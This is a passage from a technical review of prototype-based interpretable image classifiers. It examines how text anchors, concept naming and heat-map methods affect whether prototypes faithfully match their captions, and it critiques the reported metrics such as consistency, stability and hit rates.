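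A fixed assignment gives each prototype the same phrase throughout training. It suits explanations best, since the caption is known in advance, but a prototype cannot switch to another phrase if its own phrase or map is wrong. It is therefore especially important to skip the alignment loss for photographs that the phrase does not fit. One could also fix the assignment only after a few epochs of one-to-one matching, when the pairs have settled.

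ProtoPNet's replacement step swaps each prototype for the nearest training patch, which may change where the prototype activates. With any of these rules, its alignment with the text map therefore has to be measured again after this step.

### The weight of the loss

The loss weights in the two earlier studies are no guide to choosing weights for a new system, because the losses measure different quantities on different scales. Petryk and colleagues used 10,000 for bird classification and 1,000 for backgrounds, while Yang and colleagues started from 160 on ColoredMNIST and 8 on DecoyMNIST.

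If the weight is too low, the prototypes activate where they would have if trained on class labels alone, so a caption taken from the text does not reliably describe what they detect. A weight that is too high makes the prototypes reproduce the text map, including its errors, even where training on class labels alone would have led them to the right part. It may also reduce accuracy when the description leaves out the distinguishing feature.

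Yang and colleagues increased their weight by a tenth of its starting value after every epoch, so that it had nearly tripled on ColoredMNIST by the end of training. They selected the starting weight using the validation accuracy multiplied by 1 minus the alignment loss. This score favours settings that agree with the text maps, so a low alignment loss in the final model is partly a result of the selection and is weak evidence of faithfulness. The score is negative when the alignment loss exceeds 1, but they use it only to rank settings.

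A better procedure is to train with several weights, including zero, and report accuracy and each prototype's position relative to the keypoints at each weight. The zero-weight run should keep the compactness constraint. Otherwise, readers could attribute an improvement to the text when it came from making the prototypes smaller.

### Whether text is needed at test time

GALS and *Learning to Look* use text only in training. The trained classifier takes only an image, so it runs as fast as an ordinary one, and rewording the text after training can't change its predictions. PRISM's abstract describes language as an auxiliary modality that guides the learning of prototypes, which suggests that PRISM also uses text only in training.

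The drawback is that nothing checks the phrase against a new image. If a prototype trained with the map for "red crown" activates on a brown female, the display still shows "red crown", because the phrase is a record of how the prototype was trained.

ProtoLIP scores an image against a sentence, so it needs text at test time. It has 512 prototypes in 39 families and uses the words in the sentence to select families. For example, "A woman riding a bicycle" activates the prototypes for humans and vehicles. The full sentence then determines how much each selected prototype contributes to the score. If the sentence contains no words listed for any family, all 512 prototypes stay active. On four external benchmarks, the system increased the share of images in which the evidence peaks inside the described region by an average of 29 per cent relative to its baseline.

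Zhu, Faust and colleagues say that the score decomposes exactly into contributions from prototypes and image patches. The prototype contributions add up to the score because the model computes the score by summing them. The division among patches is less informative. Each prototype's contribution is spread over the image in proportion to its activation map, and any map that sums to 1 would give parts that add up to the score. The exact sum therefore doesn't show how much the score would fall if a patch were removed.

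Using text at test time for bird classification would require phrases for all 200 species, because the correct species is unknown. The system could then withhold "red crown" when the phrase matches the image poorly. But the same kind of vision-language model that produced the training maps would do this check, and if the word "red" had no effect on those maps, it would probably have no effect on the check either.

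## Tying prototypes to text directly, or naming them afterwards

Map alignment, as in PRISM, uses a description to train where a prototype activates, but doesn't specify which property activates it. Other systems connect the words to the prototype itself. They can pull the prototype's vector towards a phrase's vector during training, learn visual prototypes and textual concepts separately and then match them, or name the prototypes after visual learning is finished.

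### Pulling prototypes towards a text anchor

*GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) trains prototypes for chest X-rays. Each finding, such as active tuberculosis, has 100 prototypes, each a vector of 256 numbers scaled to length 1. A ResNet-50 and a small projector network turn the image into a 7 × 7 grid of such vectors, one per patch. A prototype's score is its highest cosine similarity to any patch.

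There is one description for each finding. The one for active tuberculosis mentions cavities, nodules and infiltrates in the upper lobes. BioViL-T, a vision-language model for radiology, turns the description into a vector of 768 numbers, and a learned matrix W reduces it to 256. Scaled to length 1, this vector is the text anchor t̂. The alignment loss is

L_align = (1/KM) Σ_k Σ_m (1 − p_km · t̂_k)

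where K is the number of findings, M is the number of prototypes for each, and p_km is prototype m of finding k. The dot product is the cosine here, because both vectors have length 1. If a finding had two prototypes with cosines of 0.9 and 0.5 to the anchor, its loss would be the average of 0.1 and 0.5, or 0.3. The loss reaches zero when every prototype coincides with its anchor.

Training also adjusts the matrix W, which makes this tie to language weaker than it looks. GRAPE's main tuberculosis dataset, TBX11K, has three findings, each with one description, while W has almost 200,000 entries. As long as no description's vector is a weighted sum of the others, some choice of W will map the three vectors to any three points. If someone swapped the descriptions of active and healed tuberculosis before training, a different W could reach exactly the same loss. The same holds for the 14 findings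 in GRAPE's second dataset, NIH ChestX-ray14. A low alignment loss is therefore no evidence that the content of a description affected its prototypes.

The loss does reduce the prototypes' variety. All 100 prototypes of a finding have the same target, and after training their average cosine to it was 0.995 on TBX11K and 0.992 on NIH. The average cosine between two prototypes of the same finding was 0.990 on TBX11K and 0.984 on NIH. These values are the squares of the first two, as one would expect if the prototypes differed from the target only in unrelated directions, like random noise. A user who sees 100 prototypes for tuberculosis is therefore in effect looking at one. Khanbayov and colleagues conclude that the loss collapses the diversity within a finding. This happened even though a mistake in their code applied the loss weight twice, reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01.

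Besides text, GRAPE needs image-level concept annotations for its first training stage. These record whether each finding is present in each X-ray, but not where it is. The boxes that doctors drew to mark locations are used only for evaluation.

The text made little difference to the results. On TBX11K, adding the alignment loss to the basic prototype model raised the macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is averaged over the classes, from 0.706 to 0.722, but scores varied by more than that between training runs. The activation map peaked inside the doctor's box in 9.7 per cent of cases, up from 7.7 per cent. With GRAPE's more flexible final classifier, adding the loss lowered that share from 11.7 to 8.7 per cent, so the 11.7 per cent that Khanbayov and colleagues compare favourably with other methods comes from a version without text alignment. On NIH, the full model with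 text scored 0.603 over five runs and the baseline 0.605.

### Adding a finding from words alone

A text anchor should make it possible to add a finding that the model has no pictures of. Khanbayov and colleagues pass the new description through BioViL-T and W and make 100 slightly different copies of the resulting anchor:

p_m = (t̂ + 0.1 ε_m) / ‖t̂ + 0.1 ε_m‖

where ε_m is a random vector of length 1. Random directions in 256 dimensions are almost perpendicular to the anchor, so each copy has a cosine of about 0.995 to it. Without the noise, the copies would be identical and would stay identical in later training. A doctor could use the new prototypes immediately or first adjust them on a few labelled X-rays.

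In the main experiments on this feature, however, the software loaded the model without its text component and replaced the anchor with a random vector. Khanbayov and colleagues disclose this and report a matched text control, which compares runs that start from the text anchor with runs that start from a random vector. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the map peaked inside the box.

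| Labelled images used | Active tuberculosis, text anchor | Active tuberculosis, random vector | Healed tuberculosis, text anchor | Healed tuberculosis, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

A point chosen at random would succeed in 6.3 per cent of active tuberculosis cases and 4.8 per cent of healed ones. Without labelled images, the text anchor succeeded in 4.7 per cent of healed cases, or two of 43. Khanbayov and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive, which seems right given three runs and scores this close to chance.

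The test was also easier than adding a finding the model had never seen. It used a fully trained model and rebuilt the prototypes of one finding after discarding them, so both W and the image network had already learned from that finding. If W had been trained on only three descriptions, it would have had little opportunity to learn where a fourth belongs.

Adding a finding can also change the model's results for the others. When Khanbayov and colleagues re-added effusion (fluid around the lung) to an NIH model from its text anchor and five labelled images, macro-F1 fell from 0.602 to 0.535. In 19 to 46 per cent of the boxes for other findings, a different finding now had the highest similarity, although the other prototypes had not moved.

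### CLIP as a filter on what a prototype learns

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ties prototypes to text more loosely. It assigns one prototype to each phrase and uses CLIP to limit which image patches each prototype can learn from, but no loss pulls the prototype towards the phrase's vector.

For CUB, twelve part names, such as "eye", "beak", "tail" and "feather", were chosen by hand. GPT-4 and GPT-4o supplied colours, patterns and shapes, and GPT-4o picked the fitting phrase for each part of each species. Every phrase is worded like "striped black head", similar to Liu and Zhang's concepts, which pair a part with an attribute. Nobody labels concepts in the training images.

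Training on one photograph then works as follows:

1. The software cuts the photograph into 49 overlapping crops of 56 × 56 pixels, one for each cell of the network's 7 × 7 grid. CLIP scores every crop against every phrase.
2. For each crop, the seven best phrases stay in play. The network compares its own patch vector with the prototypes of these seven and mixes them, giving more weight to the more similar ones.
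3. A temporary classifier predicts the species from the average of the 49 mixtures. Its errors adjust the prototypes, so a prototype learns whatever helps to tell species apart in the crops that CLIP allows it.
4. A further loss compares the prototype's activation map with a map of the cells that raise the matching concept score, and penalises the difference. Only the three best of the seven prototypes count for each cell.

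The model uses the prototypes only during training. To classify an image, it averages the patch vectors over the whole grid, computes the concept scores from that average and computes the species from the scores. A display with the caption "this region looks like the prototype for black beak" would therefore not describe a step in the decision.

The filter also cannot separate phrases that CLIP tends to select together. If "solid red head" and "solid orange head" reach the top seven for the same crops, the class labels alone determine what each prototype learns, and the two prototypes could be swapped without changing the loss. Jeon and colleagues tested the principle on images of four handwritten digits, where each digit's candidates were the correct label and two random ones. Most prototypes matched the right digit. But random distractors cancel out over many images, whereas CLIP will probably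 confuse red and orange repeatedly.

On CUB, the model's accuracy was 75.24 per cent, compared with 78.25 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 76.54 for VLG-CBM, the model with detector-filtered concepts. To check the explanations, Jeon and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the ten concepts that contributed most were visible in the photograph, instructing it to avoid being strict and to accept partial matches. GPT-4o confirmed 76.59 per cent of them, against 68.19 for VLG-CBM. With CUB's human labels in place of GPT-4o, the model still led VLG-CBM, by 62.75 per cent to 55.17.

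The evidence on location is more mixed. For concepts present in the image, the new model's highlighted area included the named part in 72.44 per cent of cases, against 65.34 per cent for LfCBM, an earlier label-free bottleneck. On average, the area covered 51.17 per cent of the part's box, up from 37.62 per cent. But the overlap divided by the combined area of highlight and box rose only from 28.33 to 29.74 per cent, so the highlights must have become larger. In a single image with these values, the highlight would be about 1.2 times the size of the box for the new model and 0.7 times for LfCBM. Part of the improvement may therefore come from highlighting more of the bird.

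Jeon and colleagues also blacked out the box around the named part. The concept score kept 79.25 per cent of its value on average, compared with 87.17 per cent for LfCBM and 90.36 per cent for VLG-CBM. Their model depends more on the right region than these two earlier models do, but a concept such as "striped blue wing" still keeps most of its score when the wing is hidden.

The ablations on CUB vary crop size and the number of candidate phrases, but not which phrase is paired with which prototype. A control could shuffle the phrases between prototypes before training and leave everything else unchanged. Without this control, the improvement could come from the localisation loss or from learning on crops, with the meaning of the phrases contributing little.

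### Ten chances to mention the right part

One result from Jeon and colleagues seems to show directly that the prototypes match their phrases. They took points where people had marked a part, such as a wing, and found the ten prototypes most similar to the image patch at each point. A point marked as a wing counted as a hit if any of the ten prototypes' phrases contained the word "wing". The hit rate was 66.48 per cent on CUB, 70.24 per cent on a set of ImageNet animals and 83.97 per cent on photographs of cars.

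They report these rates without a chance baseline, and ten attempts make a hit likely even for prototypes that have learned nothing. If a share p of all phrases mentions the part, ten random draws include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

| Share of phrases that mention the part (illustrative) | Chance of at least one hit in ten draws |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 8.3% (an even split over twelve parts) | 58% |
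| 10% | 65% |
| 15% | 80% |

Because the real shares are unknown, these figures can't tell us whether 66.48 per cent is close to chance. Someone would have to count the phrases to find out. The shares probably differ a good deal between parts. The wing and the belly, for example, can have many combinations of colour and pattern, while an eye can't have a pattern at all.

Counting phrases gives only a rough baseline, because the ten nearest prototypes are not independent draws. Prototypes with similar vectors tend to appear together, and their phrases may all mention the same part. A better baseline is the average hit rate over a few hundred random shuffles of the phrases among the prototypes, with the trained prototypes and marked points unchanged. Repeating the test with random points elsewhere on the same bird would also help. If the wing prototypes are among the nearest ten just as often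 for points on the belly, they are responding to the bird in general rather than to its wing.

A third comparison could use CLIP's own top ten phrases for each crop. CLIP selected the candidate phrases during training, so a trained model that does no better than CLIP has only learned to reproduce CLIP's selections.

The hit rate could also be too low. Jeon and colleagues point out that "solid orange feather" may describe a patch correctly without naming its part, and the test counts it as a miss. On the other hand, "solid black wing" counts as a hit on a yellow wing, because the test checks only the part and ignores the adjectives.

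Another of their checks is harder to pass by luck. For each concept present in an image, they ranked the 49 grid cells by similarity to the concept's prototype and found the highest-ranked cell inside the part's box. For most prototypes, this was the top-ranked cell overall. This test allows only one attempt, while the hit rate allows ten, although a large part such as a wing may fill many cells and so be easier to hit by chance. Reporting the hit rate for the single nearest prototype, alongside the shuffled baseline, would make the two checks more comparable.

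### Learning pictures and words apart, then matching them

*Align2Concept* (2024) learns visual prototypes and textual concepts separately and then matches them. Zhang and colleagues' global-local alignment network (2026) takes the same approach and, as its name indicates, works with both the whole image and its parts. Because matching comes later, the model can first learn a prototype from the images, and a poor phrase does less damage than it would if it anchored the prototype from the start.

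Matching each prototype to its nearest phrase gives every prototype a name, even when another phrase fits almost as well or no phrase fits. Suppose a prototype responds to a mixture of red colour and pointed outline, and its similarity is 0.27 to "red crown", 0.26 to "pointed crest" and 0.22 to "yellow legs". A rule that picks the best match will display "red crown" and drop "pointed crest". If another prototype responds to blurred leaves and the list contains only bird parts, the same rule will name it after a bird part.

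A builder can reduce both errors by adding background phrases to the list and leaving a prototype unnamed when its best match is weak or only slightly better than the second. Showing the second-best match would also help, because a reader who sees both "red crown" and "pointed crest" knows it's unclear whether the prototype represents colour or shape.

Systems that learn a matrix to align prototype vectors with phrase vectors need a further check, as GRAPE's W does, because a flexible matrix can fit the pairs it learned from even if the pairing is arbitrary. The check is to set some pairs aside, learn the matrix from the rest and see whether the held-out prototypes land near their own phrases.

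### Naming parts after visual learning

SPANet (Wan, Wang and Chen, 2024) combines the location of a part with a description of it, and attaches the words alongside the visual learning. Its local fine-tuning uses image-level concept labels, so annotators must record which photographs show a red crown, but not where the crown is. A comparison of annotation requirements should therefore group SPANet with GRAPE and the original concept bottlenecks, not with systems that need only class labels and a vision-language model.

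*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) completely separates learning prototypes from naming them. It uses a frozen DINOv2, an image model trained without text or labels, and learns a bank of 1,024 prototypes, which the paper calls concepts. For each photograph, it selects the 16 concepts that best cover the image, then assigns every cell of a 32 × 32 grid to exactly one of them.

A crown can be red or brown, so the system also stores how each occurrence differs from its prototype. It averages the patch vectors in the concept's region, scales the average and the prototype to length 1, and subtracts one from the other. It then replaces the difference with the closest available code, which Pardyl and colleagues call an attribute. A small network reconstructs DINOv2's vector for the whole image from the concepts, their positions and the attributes. Training rewards accurate reconstruction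 and compact, distinct regions. Class labels are used only afterwards, to train a linear classifier on the reconstructed vector.

This lowers accuracy only slightly. The classifier reached 89.4 per cent on CUB and 83.2 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 90.4 and 83.4 per cent for DINOv2's own vector.

DisParQ's concepts also stayed on the same parts more consistently than those of CFM, which finds its concepts in a language-aligned model and names them from a word list. On PartImageNet, a set of photographs with outlined parts, DisParQ scored 16.3 per cent and CFM 12.4 per cent on consistency, which measures whether a concept covers the same part in every image. In a study with 120 participants, people matched a concept to the correct one of four regions in a new image 69 per cent of the time with DisParQ and 53 per cent with CFM, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

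These results show that a system can find recurring parts without any text, but not that text makes parts worse, because CFM uses a different image model. When Pardyl and colleagues tried DisParQ with several image models, DINOv2 gave the best concepts on seven of eight measures, so some of DisParQ's advantage over CFM probably comes from DINOv2.

Pardyl and colleagues name the concepts only after they are finished, by aligning them with a fixed vocabulary, and evaluate the retrieved names in a separate step. The names do not influence the predictions, so replacing them all with random words would leave the accuracy unchanged. A text control on accuracy therefore cannot show whether a name is right, which requires an experiment on the concept itself.

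The consistency score of 16.3 per cent was the best in the comparison, but for many of the concepts, no single part name will probably fit. Some of the disagreement may come from the annotations, since a learned concept can be finer than the outlined part.

Even a correct part name leaves out the information in the attribute. The classifier depends on this information, since removing the attributes lowered accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. Attributes are hard to put into words because each consists of 16 numbers with 64 possible values, which allows almost 10²⁹ combinations. Every concept also has its own code table, so the code for a red crown has no fixed relation to the code for a red wing, and someone would have to identify "red" again for each part. Pardyl and colleagues also report that the attributes inherit some class structure from DINOv2, so a code that looks like "red" could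 partly mean "cardinal".

They report a reference point for one of their own measures, which makes it easier to judge than the ten-prototype hit rate. Given one part region, the system searched for the same part in other photographs, and its first result was correct 79.7 per cent of the time, compared with 43.9 per cent for a method based only on which parts tend to occur together.

### Prototypes as evidence for what a word means

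*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) reverses the approach of the systems above by using prototypes to explain words. It addresses the problem that a concept bottleneck's labels may not match what its units have learned.

Their model cuts the image into parts, assigns each part to its most similar prototype and gives it the concepts listed for that prototype. A table shows each prototype as a picture beside its list of concepts, which makes the meaning of each concept explicit. If only two prototypes have "red" in their lists, the model labels a part red exactly when its most similar prototype is one of those two.

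The pictures would be poor evidence if a prototype's vector contained information that its picture did not show. To prevent this, the model decodes the vector into a picture, encodes that picture as a new vector and uses only the new vector. Halfway through training, it also replaces each prototype with the nearest image part from the training set, much as ProtoPNet does. When it analyses a part, it masks the rest of the image, so pixels outside the part cannot affect that part's concepts, whereas ProtoPNet's heat maps do not rule out influence from pixels outside the highlighted area.

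Because the table is part of the computation, a user who finds a mistake can correct it in the table. Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on coloured digits, some of them wrongly labelled, and then edited the lists for prototypes whose pictures did not match them. Concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent. Deleting those prototypes instead raised it from 92.9 to 96.9 per cent.

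The words come from concept annotations on the training images, which Colamonaco and colleagues suggest a vision-language model could supply. For faces and digits, they also used human-annotated masks to train the step that finds the parts. On celebrity faces, the model's concept accuracy was 2.8 points lower than that of an ordinary concept bottleneck. On CUB, it was about as accurate as the bottleneck, at 90.0 per cent for concepts and 63.4 per cent for species.

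On CUB, however, the model treats the whole photograph as a single part, so each prototype is an entire bird picture and "red crown" means "looks like one of these photographs". A reader cannot tell whether the crown matters. If all the pictures listed for "red crown" are cardinals, the model may have learned to recognize cardinals rather than red crowns.

The table is more informative with smaller parts. Colamonaco and colleagues found that the prototypes for brown hair showed different hairstyles, so hairstyle did not seem to matter for that concept. Several varied pictures narrow down a meaning better than one, but a person still has to notice what they share. Colamonaco and colleagues object that *Align2Concept* and the locality-aware model provide no explicit picture of each prototype, which makes it impossible to verify what a concept means.

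### Narrow prototypes or loose names

| System | Human labels used in training | Role of the text | CUB accuracy (%) | Network without concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE | Diagnosis, findings in each image | Anchor for prototypes | – | – |
| Locality-aware model | Species | Filter on what each prototype learns | 75.24 | 78.25 |
| DisParQ | Species, for the final classifier only | Names after training | 89.4 | 90.4 |
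| Prototype-Grounded Concept Model | Species, concepts in each image | Labels that prototypes illustrate | 63.4 | 64.5 |

Most of the differences in accuracy come from the image networks, as the last column shows. The explanations lower accuracy by about one point in DisParQ and the prototype-grounded model, and by three in the locality-aware model.

Text anchors limit prototypes to what somebody has described. If two warblers differ in a wing pattern that no description mentions, no prototype will be anchored to that pattern. The classifier must then either do without it or represent it in a prototype named for something else. The second outcome is quite possible in GRAPE, because the projector trains together with the prototypes and can move any useful image feature close to an anchor. The anchors therefore fix the vocabulary in advance but don't guarantee that a prototype detects what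 its text describes. For example, an X-ray marker that happens to accompany tuberculosis could end up close to an anchor as easily as a lesion could.

Naming a prototype after training leaves it free to learn the wing pattern, but can also give a single name to a mixture of things. Nauta's clip-art prototype, for example, covers both sun and dog, and a naming rule would have to label it as one or the other. Other mixtures are less obvious. A prototype's ten strongest patches might show six red crowns, three red berries and a red leaf. "Red crown" fits most of them, and a reader who sees only the top few patches would accept it, but "red" describes the prototype better. The rule could find that better name if its vocabulary included single properties and single parts as well as pairs such as "red crown".

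The present evidence favors learning the parts visually and naming them later. DisParQ learned consistent parts without text, whereas GRAPE's control showed no reliable benefit from its anchors, and the locality-aware model has not been tested against a comparable control. A system trained on hundreds of descriptions instead of three could change this, because its matrix would have to learn something about how descriptions relate to images.

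A builder can also use the two approaches to check each other. After training with text anchors, the builder can hide each prototype's phrase and have a naming rule choose one from the whole vocabulary, using only the image patches that most activate the prototype. The rule should use a different vision-language model from the one that supplied the anchors, or it may repeat the same mistakes. If the rule returns "tree bark" for a prototype anchored to "red crown", explanations should not use "red crown" for that prototype. If it returns "red crown", the anchor matches the patches, but this doesn't show which property of those patches activates the prototype.

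## Measuring where prototypes activate and how much the text changed

A label such as "red crown" is useful only if the prototype activates on the crown across photographs. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue et al., 2022) uses CUB's keypoints to define two scores for this, consistency and stability, which later papers have used to compare prototype networks. Neither score uses the label, and both depend on a heat map that may be misplaced. A high score also doesn't show that text helped, because systems without text now score highly too.

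### Consistency, stability and purity

To compute the consistency score, Huang and colleagues take each prototype and go through the test images of its class:

1. They enlarge the activation map to the size of the photograph and centre a box of 72 × 72 pixels on its highest point. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the box covers about a tenth of the area.
2. They record which of CUB's 15 keypoints lie inside the box.
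3. For each body part, they divide the number of images in which the box contains the part by the number in which the part is visible.
4. If the largest of these 15 shares is at least 0.8, the prototype counts as consistent.

The score is the percentage of prototypes that pass. One prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo has a share of 0.97 because it activates on the head in nearly every photograph. Another prototype for the same species fails because it activates on the wing, belly or feet in different photographs.

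The stability score measures whether a prototype stays on the same part when the image changes slightly. Huang and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and repeat the first two steps. An image counts as stable if the box contains exactly the same keypoints as before. The score averages this result over the images and prototypes. In their supplement, Huang and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's score on a ResNet-34 backbone falls from 53.8 to 26.2 per cent when the noise is optimised to move the activation map.

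Under this definition, a box on empty sky counts as stable because it contains no keypoints before or after the noise. A network whose prototypes always activate on the background could therefore get a perfect stability score.

The purity score from the PIP-Net work uses only the ten image patches that activate a prototype most. It is the share of these patches that contain the same part, averaged over all prototypes, and it has no pass mark. Purity can be much more favourable than consistency. Suppose a prototype's ten strongest patches all show crowns, but it activates most strongly on the wing in the other 20 test photographs of its species. Its purity is 1.0, while the crown's share in the consistency test is 10/30, or 0.33.

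ProtoPNet's consistency was between 15.1 and 31.6 per cent on the five convolutional backbones that Huang and colleagues tested. Most of its prototypes therefore did not consistently activate on the same object part across images, even though the examples in papers usually look convincing.

### A consistent prototype with the wrong label

Suppose a prototype is labeled "yellow beak" and its species has 30 test photographs, all showing both the crown and the beak. The box contains the crown in 26 photographs (0.87) and the beak in 21 (0.70). The prototype counts as consistent because the crown's share is above 0.8, even though its label names the beak, whose share is below that threshold. The measure also doesn't check color, so the prototype would still count as consistent if every beak were black.

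How often a part is visible can change the result. If the beak were visible in only 24 of the 30 photographs, its share would be 21/24, or 0.875, and it would pass as well. Several parts of the head are quite likely to pass together, because a box of 72 × 72 pixels can contain the crown, forehead, beak and an eye at once. The score then shows that the prototype stays on the head, but not which part it detects.

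For a captioned prototype, it would be more informative to report the share for the named part (0.70 in the example) next to the highest share for any other part. If the two shares are close, the box is too large to separate the parts, and "head" may be the most specific label that the keypoints support.

The threshold also separates prototypes that barely differ. A prototype that lands on the crown in 24 of 30 photographs passes, but one with 23 fails. If many prototypes have shares near 0.8, a slight change in training can shift the score by several points, so a histogram of the shares is a useful addition to the percentage.

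### Pixels outside the highlighted patch

A patch vector's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it, and it can extend far outside the patch. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, calculated that in most earlier prototype networks the average receptive field covers the entire image. The smallest average they found was about 70 per cent of the image, for a VGG-19 backbone.

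They also point out that nothing forces a cell in the network's grid to correspond to the same position in the photograph. For example, swapping the grid's rows and columns in ProtoPNet would not change any predictions, because the network uses only the highest similarity, not its position, but the heat map would highlight a different part of the bird.

A large receptive field shows that distant pixels could affect a prototype's score, but not how much. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much they can affect it in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each CUB test image, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the highlighted region, the top 10 per cent of its activation map. An optimiser then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, to lower the prototype's score.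 If the score depended only on the pixels in the box, it would not change.

The table shows the results with a ResNet-34 backbone, averaged over three training runs. "Box shift" is 1 minus the ratio of the old and new boxes' overlap to their combined area. "Score lost" is the drop in the prototype's highest activation. "Overtaken by" is the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that score higher. The repaired versions use the training changes described below.

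| Network | Box shift (%) | Score lost (%) | Overtaken by | Accuracy before and after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 → 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 → 75.8 |
| TesNet, repaired | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 → 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 → 77.4 |
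| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 → 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 → 78.0 |

TesNet, ProtoPool and ProtoTree are variants of ProtoPNet. TesNet compares vectors by projection instead of distance and pushes prototypes apart, ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree. ProtoPNet lost almost a quarter of its highest score. In the earlier example, a loss of that size would reduce the contribution of "red crown" from 2.88 to about 2.20, even though no pixel of the highlighted crown had changed.

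These figures come from a deliberate attack, so they show how much outside pixels can affect a score, not how much they contribute to it in ordinary photographs. The percentages of lost score are hard to compare between networks because ProtoPNet's logarithm and TesNet's projection put scores on different scales. Accuracy doesn't depend on those scales, and by that measure ProtoTree was the most vulnerable of the four networks, losing 12.1 points.

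Sacha and colleagues propose two fixes. The simpler one covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images, which teaches the network to recognise a part when its surroundings are missing. The other passes each image through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and penalises any change in the activation map. The second pass makes training take about 40 per cent longer.

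On CUB, the random rectangles alone cut ProtoPNet's lost score from 23.7 to 5.0 per cent and raised its accuracy from 76.4 to 78.6 per cent. On photographs of cars, the rectangles alone barely changed the lost score (28.4 against 28.3 per cent), but adding the second pass reduced it to 1.3 per cent without lowering accuracy. Neither repair helped ProtoPool much. Part of the improvement in the other networks may be specific to this test, because the second pass and the benchmark use the same rule to choose the highlighted region.

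The second pass could be especially useful with map alignment, because it would penalise a network that moves evidence from the wing into the patch vector at the crown.

### Pictures that point to the wrong place

A prototype's visualisation sometimes fails to highlight the bird even when the network is using it. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, compared the usual enlarged activation map with two methods that trace a prototype's score back to individual pixels. SmoothGrads averages the gradients of the score over several noisy copies of the image. Prototype relevance propagation (PRP) passes the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the pixels.

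They tested each method by blacking out the pixels it ranked highest, in steps of 0.1 per cent up to 2 per cent of the image, and measuring what fraction of the similarity score remained. With a good map, the fraction drops quickly because the deleted pixels are the ones that matter to the score. The table gives the average fraction remaining for patches in CUB test images, with a ResNet-50 backbone.

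| Method of drawing the patch | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged activation map | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrads | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| PRP | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Random pixels | 0.93 | 0.98 |

For ProtoTree, deleting the pixels that the enlarged map marked as most important was barely more damaging than deleting random ones. The gap between methods was smaller for ProtoPNet, partly because its photographs were cropped to the bird, so even an inaccurate map was likely to mark part of the bird.

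The choice of method also changes what a user would conclude about the network. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5 per cent of it overlapped the bird. With enlarged maps, 35.4 per cent of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9 per cent of its patches in test images were background. With PRP, both figures were 0.5 per cent. Someone looking at the enlarged maps would think the network recognised many birds by branches and leaves, when it was mostly using the birds themselves.

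For a ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone, PRP still placed 10.0 per cent of prototypes and 16.6 per cent of test patches on the background, compared with 15.4 and 23.3 per cent for enlarged maps.

Captions are therefore accurate only if the naming rule receives the right pixels. If the heat map misses the crown and the crop shows a branch instead, the rule may name the prototype "tree bark", which fits the crop but misdescribes the network.

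### Tying the heat map to the pixels

Carmichael and colleagues' system, PixPNet, calculates the exact receptive field of every patch vector. To draw a heat map, it assigns each patch's similarity score to every pixel in its receptive field and keeps the highest score where fields overlap. It also takes its patch vectors from an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller.

The smallest average receptive field in the main comparison is 9.69 per cent of the image, about the area of a 70 × 70 square in a 224 × 224 photograph. That version reached 75.3 per cent accuracy on uncropped CUB images, compared with 79.8 and 81.8 per cent for versions with receptive fields of 52.5 and 100 per cent. Limiting the evidence to something close to a bird part therefore lowered accuracy by 6.5 points relative to the full-image version, although these versions also use different backbones.

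Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only prototype network that truly localises to object parts. The description fits the 9.69 per cent version much better than the version whose patches can depend on the whole image.

To compare heat maps, they started from an image of random pixels and restored the original pixels in the order each map gave. With the smallest-field version, the prototype's score recovered after 13.0 per cent of the pixels were restored using the new map, and after 84.1 per cent using the enlarged activation map.

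They also scored the same kind of network with both ways of drawing the map, and the results affect every comparison of consistency scores. With a VGG-16 backbone and a receptive field of 52.5 per cent, consistency was 44.1 per cent with the enlarged map and 69.5 per cent with the new one, at the same accuracy. With a ResNet-50, consistency fell from 53.5 per cent with the enlarged map to 47.9 per cent with the new one.

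Changing how the heat map is drawn can thus move the score by 25 points without changing how the network classifies. A paper that introduces both text guidance and a new kind of heat map must therefore score its baseline with the new heat map too. Carmichael and colleagues also criticise the fixed 72 × 72 box because it ignores the network's receptive field, but they used it to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

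### High scores without any text

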